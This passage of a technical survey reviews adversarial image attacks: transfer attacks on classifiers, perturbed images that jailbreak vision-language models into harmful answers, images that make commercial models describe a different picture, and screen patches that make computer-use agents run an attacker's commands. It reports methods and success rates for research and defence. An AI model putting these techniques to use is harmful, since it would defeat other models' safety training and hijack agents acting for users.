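| DiffAttack | 60.9 | 34.6 | 61.2 | 53.1 | 0.137 |
| DiffAdvMAP | 60.9 | 36.4 | 62.2 | 50.7 | 0.136 |
| IDATA | 62.7 | 37.6 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 0.133 |

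IDATA had the highest average for every surrogate, though its lead over the best earlier diffusion attack was at most 1.8 points. Its lead over the capped attacks was much larger and came mainly from targets with a different design. IDATA perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled the similar VGG-19 on 78.8% of images, compared with 75.8% for DI-FGSM. On the transformer Swin-B, the rates were 59.3% and 17.7%. On Inception-v3, PI-FGSM did better than IDATA, with 76.0% against 71.3%.

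All attacks used the same 1,000 photographs and the same networks, and none queried the targets. Pan and colleagues ran the competing attacks with their default settings and did not state the caps. They did not give the attacks equal computation or equal visual distortion. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, every attack except ACA had a similar LPIPS distance, so the comparison is fairest there. With Swin-B, the LPIPS distance was 0.358 for PI-FGSM and 0.128 for IDATA. Unlike the capped attacks, IDATA optimises LPIPS directly, so a study with human viewers might rank the attacks differently.

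The success rates include the images, 10.6% on average, that the targets mislabelled before any attack. This inflates all the rates in the table, but it can't explain the gap between IDATA and the capped attacks.

Removing the cap is not enough to explain that gap, because a capped attacker could produce exactly the same pictures if the cap were wide enough to contain all of IDATA's pixel changes. The diffusion model must therefore help by guiding the search towards changes that transfer, which a surrogate's gradient with respect to the pixels often fails to do.

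With Mixer-B as the surrogate, IDATA also had an average success rate of 62.8% against four adversarially trained networks, compared with 29.5% for DI-FGSM. Those networks come from work published in 2017 and 2018, so the result is little evidence of how IDATA would do against newer defences, such as the 2020 adversarially trained model that reduced LGV's success to 2.17%.

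## Images that steer vision-language models and agents

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a vision-language model takes an image and text and writes a reply. An attacker can therefore aim for a false description, an answer the model would normally refuse to give or, if the model operates a computer, an action. The bounds on the image work as before, but success is harder to define, and the attacker doesn't always have to keep the perturbation small.

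### How an image reaches the language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a fixed table to replace each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. For an image, a vision encoder produces lists of numbers, and a smaller network called the connector converts these into the same form as token embeddings. The language model then processes image and text as one sequence. In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, a 224 × 224 pixel image takes up 32 positions in that sequence.

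Projected gradient descent works on a vision-language model's input image as it does on classifiers, because pixels can change in tiny steps and the gradient can be computed from the model's reply back to every pixel. A text attack can only swap one token for another, and gradients poorly predict the effect of such large changes.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared text and image attacks on MiniGPT-4 in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. Their text attack could use any 32 tokens and took about 12 times as much computation, but it reached a worse loss than an image attack with a cap of 16/255. They warn that better text optimisers might narrow the gap.

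They also count about 10^362,507 possible images of this size, compared with 10^128 possible 32-word texts from a vocabulary of 10,000. Capping the change to each value at 16/255 still leaves up to 33 levels per value, or up to about 10^228,579 images.

### Harmful answers with and without a cap

Qi and colleagues optimised images to make a model more likely to produce 66 harmful sentences. They then paired each image with new requests to test whether it worked as a general jailbreak. The attacks that capped the change to each pixel started from a photograph of a panda, while the uncapped attack started from random noise and was limited only by the valid pixel range.

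For MiniGPT-4, they read ten answers to each of 40 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful.

| Image | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Cap of 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Cap of 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Cap of 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
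| No cap | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

Even the tightest cap raised the rate in every category. Looser caps kept raising it in the first two categories, but in the other two the rate peaked at a cap of 32/255.

A larger automated test used 1,225 text prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies. The next table gives the percentage of replies from MiniGPT-4 and two other open models of that year that had at least one kind of toxicity.

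| Image | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| Cap of 16/255 | 53.6 | 61.3 | 30.3 |
| Cap of 32/255 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 52.3 |
| Cap of 64/255 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 51.5 |
| No cap | 66.0 | 55.7 | 50.6 |

The caps rank differently on different models. On InstructBLIP, the tightest cap did best and the uncapped image did worst, though the standard deviations of 3 to 5 points are about as large as the differences. On LLaVA, whose language model had more safety training, a cap of 16/255 was clearly too tight for the full effect, and loosening it beyond 32/255 added nothing.

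These reversals are consistent with the rule that a larger box can't weaken the best attack, because that rule applies only to the quantity the attacker maximises, here the probability of the 66 sentences. An uncapped image may raise that probability more than a capped one yet have less effect on the model's replies to other prompts. The different starting images could also have contributed to the reversals.

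The cap also affected DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. On MiniGPT-4, DiffPure worked less well against images with smaller caps, even though small perturbations should be the easiest to remove. Averaged over three noise levels, 45% of replies were toxic after cleaning the 16/255 image, 39% for 32/255, 35% for 64/255 and 33% for the uncapped image, which is about the rate without an attack. Qi and colleagues expect that an attack designed around DiffPure could do better.

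### Jailbreak images shown to other models

Qi and colleagues also showed each image to the two models it was not made for. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies.

| Surrogate → target | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 57.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 | 46.5 |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 41.2 |
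| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 44.8 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 6.5 |

The image made under the tightest cap transferred best in four of the six model pairs. In 7 of the 24 attacks, the target's replies were less toxic than without an attack. The paper's main text gives only the best of the four images for each pair, which makes transfer look more dependable than it was. Toxicity rose most in transfers between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use versions of the language model Vicuna.

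Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models. They counted an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and useful to someone with harmful aims, a stricter standard than toxicity. They assumed the attacker could set each pixel value to any of its 256 levels, so the only box was the pixel range.

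Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 steps. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. But the images had little or no effect on models outside the attacked group, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with a model in the group.

Images transferred only between closely related models. An image made on one model raised the harmfulness score of three others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. These models had started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. When Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight such models together, transfer to a ninth was nearly complete, with one exception. No image transferred to a model whose developers had trained the connector alone before training it with the language model.

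### False descriptions from commercial models

Attacks that aim for a false description transfer far better. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model describe a chosen target picture instead of the one it was shown. Their method, M-Attack, uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates rather than a complete vision-language model. CLIP is a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. At each step, M-Attack crops a random part of the altered image and moves the crop's embedding towards that of the target picture.

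*FRA-Attack* is a later method from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). The table shows how both methods' success rates, in percent, depended on the cap. The last column is an average over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Cap | M-Attack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 Flash | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | FRA-Attack, three newer models |
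|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26 | 11 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 8/255 | 82 | 46 | 5 | 28.3 |
| 16/255 | 95 | 78 | 29 | 60.0 |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 80.0 |

Success rose with the cap in every column. Extra computation helped much less. At 16/255, going from 300 to 500 steps raised FRA-Attack's success by only 2.3 points, while doubling the cap raised it by 20 points.

M-Attack's success rates depend on a lenient measure. A language model scores the similarity between the replies to the altered and target pictures, and any score above 0.3 counts as a success. By a stricter measure, GPT-4o's description contained all of the target's keywords for only 12% of images at 8/255 and 13% at 16/255, so raising the cap mostly added partial matches.

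*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found that the success rate rose with the cap. At a cap of 16, however, the rate was no more than 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini, so the method matters at least as much as the cap.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, vary the perturbation cap across the image. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of the image and asks a vision-language model what the image shows. It allows the full cap of 16/255 in the regions where covering changes the answer most, and sets tighter bounds elsewhere. VISTA can query either an open model or the target itself. In the table, FOA-Attack is an earlier attack with a uniform cap, and all figures are success rates in percent.

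| Attack at 16/255 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96 | 81 | 9 |
| FOA-Attack | 92 | 84 | 20 |
| VISTA, questions to an open model | 93 | 81 | 64 |
| VISTA, 121 questions to the target | 97 | 85 | 70 |

Because VISTA's box lies inside the uniform box, its gain on Claude must come from a better search. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the map of sensitive regions, success on Claude fell from 70% to 19%. The map also guides the gradients and the weighting of the surrogates, so the drop can't be attributed to the unequal bounds alone.

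Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents a successor to M-Attack that fooled GPT-6 Astra on 60% of images, GPT-6.1 Sol on 61% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 97%. Earlier attacks reached 85% to 87% on that Claude model, although Claude had been the hardest of the three model families to fool in the 2025 tests.

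A looser cap can also fail to help an attacker who has the model's weights. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on the small open model Granite-Vision-3.2-2B succeeded more than 45% of the time at the larger caps, but attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded only about 2% of the time at every cap. The paper interprets this as a sign of robustness. However, a success rate that doesn't rise with the bound is also one of Athalye and colleagues' five signs of hidden gradients, so Phi-3.5-Vision needs to be tested with other attacks.

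### Why descriptions transfer better than jailbreaks

Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks differ from M-Attack in goal, surrogate and cap, so comparing their results can't show how much each difference contributes. Other experiments provide evidence about each difference separately.

To change a description, an attacker only has to make the vision encoder's output resemble that of another picture. The language model then describes what it receives, as it normally would. A jailbreak has to make the language model depart from its trained behaviour, and the image can affect the language model only through a connector that differs from model to model. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks did not transfer to the model with the separately trained connector, which supports this explanation.

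*Seeing No Evil* (2026) made jailbreak images on the open model Qwen-VL with a cap of 32/255. They succeeded on average on 17.0% of requests to GPT-4o, 29.6% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. With half that cap, M-Attack had changed GPT-4o's descriptions 95% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only 29% of the time. From this rough comparison, the attack's goal seems to matter a great deal for GPT-4o and less for Claude.

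The jailbreak rates may also include requests that the models would have answered anyway, because the study compares its images with those of an older attack, not with ordinary pictures. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a case when they took a prompt that another group had presented as a successful transfer to LLaVA, left out the image, and got nearly the same harmful answer.

The choice of surrogate could also explain part of the difference. M-Attack worked much better with several CLIP encoders than with one, which suggests that different encoders represent a picture's content in similar ways. Schaeffer and colleagues used eight complete vision-language models, but this didn't help unless the models were closely related to the target.

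The cap is a less convincing explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that their images were too loosely constrained, so the optimiser could always find a solution that worked only on the attacked models. Qi and colleagues' results are consistent with this idea in the four pairs where the tightest cap transferred best. But the number of possible images has only 37% fewer digits with a cap of 16/255 than with no cap, and description attacks transferred better with looser caps.

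Matching random crops instead of whole pictures, another way to restrict the search, seems to help transfer more. When Li and colleagues matched whole pictures, the altered image came closest to the target picture on the surrogates but transferred worst. With crops, the perturbation has to work in many partial views, which makes it harder to fit the peculiarities of one encoder.

### A patch on an agent's screen

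Some vision-language models now operate computers as agents. The agent takes a screenshot, a parser program marks the buttons and text on it, and the model reads the marked screenshot and writes commands for the computer to run. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered part of the screen so that the agent would carry out an attacker's commands instead of the user's. They altered either the centre of the desktop background or a picture in a social media post, each about a seventh of the screen.

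Inside this patch, every change must be a whole number of levels on the 0–255 scale and no larger than the cap. Outside it, both bounds are zero. The image also has to survive the agent's own processing. Their experiments apply all these constraints together, but the linear case gives an idea of what each one costs:

- **Screen region.** If all weights have about the same size, an attacker who controls a seventh of the screen can achieve about a seventh of the gain that the same cap would allow on the whole screen.
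- **Whole numbers.** If the cap is a whole number of levels, so are the corners of the box. The best attack on a linear score is therefore already valid, and rounding costs nothing. On a network it may cost a little.
- **Parser.** The perturbation must not change what the parser marks. Aichberger and colleagues checked this regularly and were ready to return to an earlier version, but they never had to, which they attribute to the small cap.
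- **Resizing.** The agent changes the screenshot's size before the model sees it. If it averages four neighbouring pixels, changes of +c, −c, +c and −c cancel out, while four changes of +c survive in full. An attack that ignores resizing can lose its effect, but one that accounts for it can choose coarser patterns and still use the whole cap.

The image took more computation to optimize the more situations it had to cover. An image for one user request and one screenshot took up to 600 steps on the desktop and 3,000 in the social media post. Covering all combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots took 20,000 and 28,000 steps, respectively, and covering three models as well took about 74,000 on the desktop.

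An image made for a single screenshot never worked on a different one. The images made for many situations did much better. The next table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model wrote exactly the attacker's commands, as a range over the settings tested. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, and at temperature 1 it picks at random according to the tokens' probabilities.

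| Test of the broader images | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and screenshots used to make them | 100 | 90–93 |
| New requests and screenshots | 100 | 75–90 |
| New requests, screenshots and parser | 40–98 | 24–71 |
| New screenshots, reached in the middle of a task | 42–67 | 38–45 |

The image made for three models worked on each of them in over 90% of attempts. It failed on a fourth, although all four belonged to the Llama 3.2 family and one of the three was the same size as the fourth. Aichberger and colleagues link this failure to Schaeffer and colleagues' results. The attacker therefore needs to know which model the agent uses, or to make the image for several likely models that include it.

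A model can write the intended commands without causing harm, so *AgentHijack* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a file changed. It creates each patch using the same model it attacks, so its main experiments don't test transfer.

### When the change has to be invisible

Qi and colleagues point out that, in their threat model, a user who wants forbidden answers from their own copy of a model does not need to hide the image from anyone, so the pixel range is the only real constraint. Adversarial training or a robustness certificate for small perturbation caps therefore offers little protection against such a user, who can exceed those caps.

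An attack that aims for a false description needs a limit on how much it changes the picture, just as an attack on a classifier does. If the attacker replaces the whole picture, the new description is correct. A jailbreak doesn't need a limit for this reason, because the harmful answer is a failure whatever the picture shows.

Someone who plants an image for another person's agent may have to hide the change, depending on who will see it. A user might remove a strange wallpaper, and a website might reject a noisy picture. If the agent works unattended, perhaps nobody will look at the screen until after the attack. The attacker in *AgentHijack* controls a visible region of a web page. *MIRAGE* (2026) instead prioritizes invisibility for images aimed at web agents, and describes how this limits their transfer.

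When the change must be invisible, a cap on its size is only a rough guide. *VIP* (2025) describes an attack that hides parts of a picture from vision-language models to protect privacy. Its images scored higher on quality with no cap than with a cap of 0.2, or 51 steps on the 0–255 scale. The paper attributes this to the image's texture, which is also the basis of Croce and Hein's per-pixel bounds. An attacker could also apply those bounds to a wallpaper or a post.
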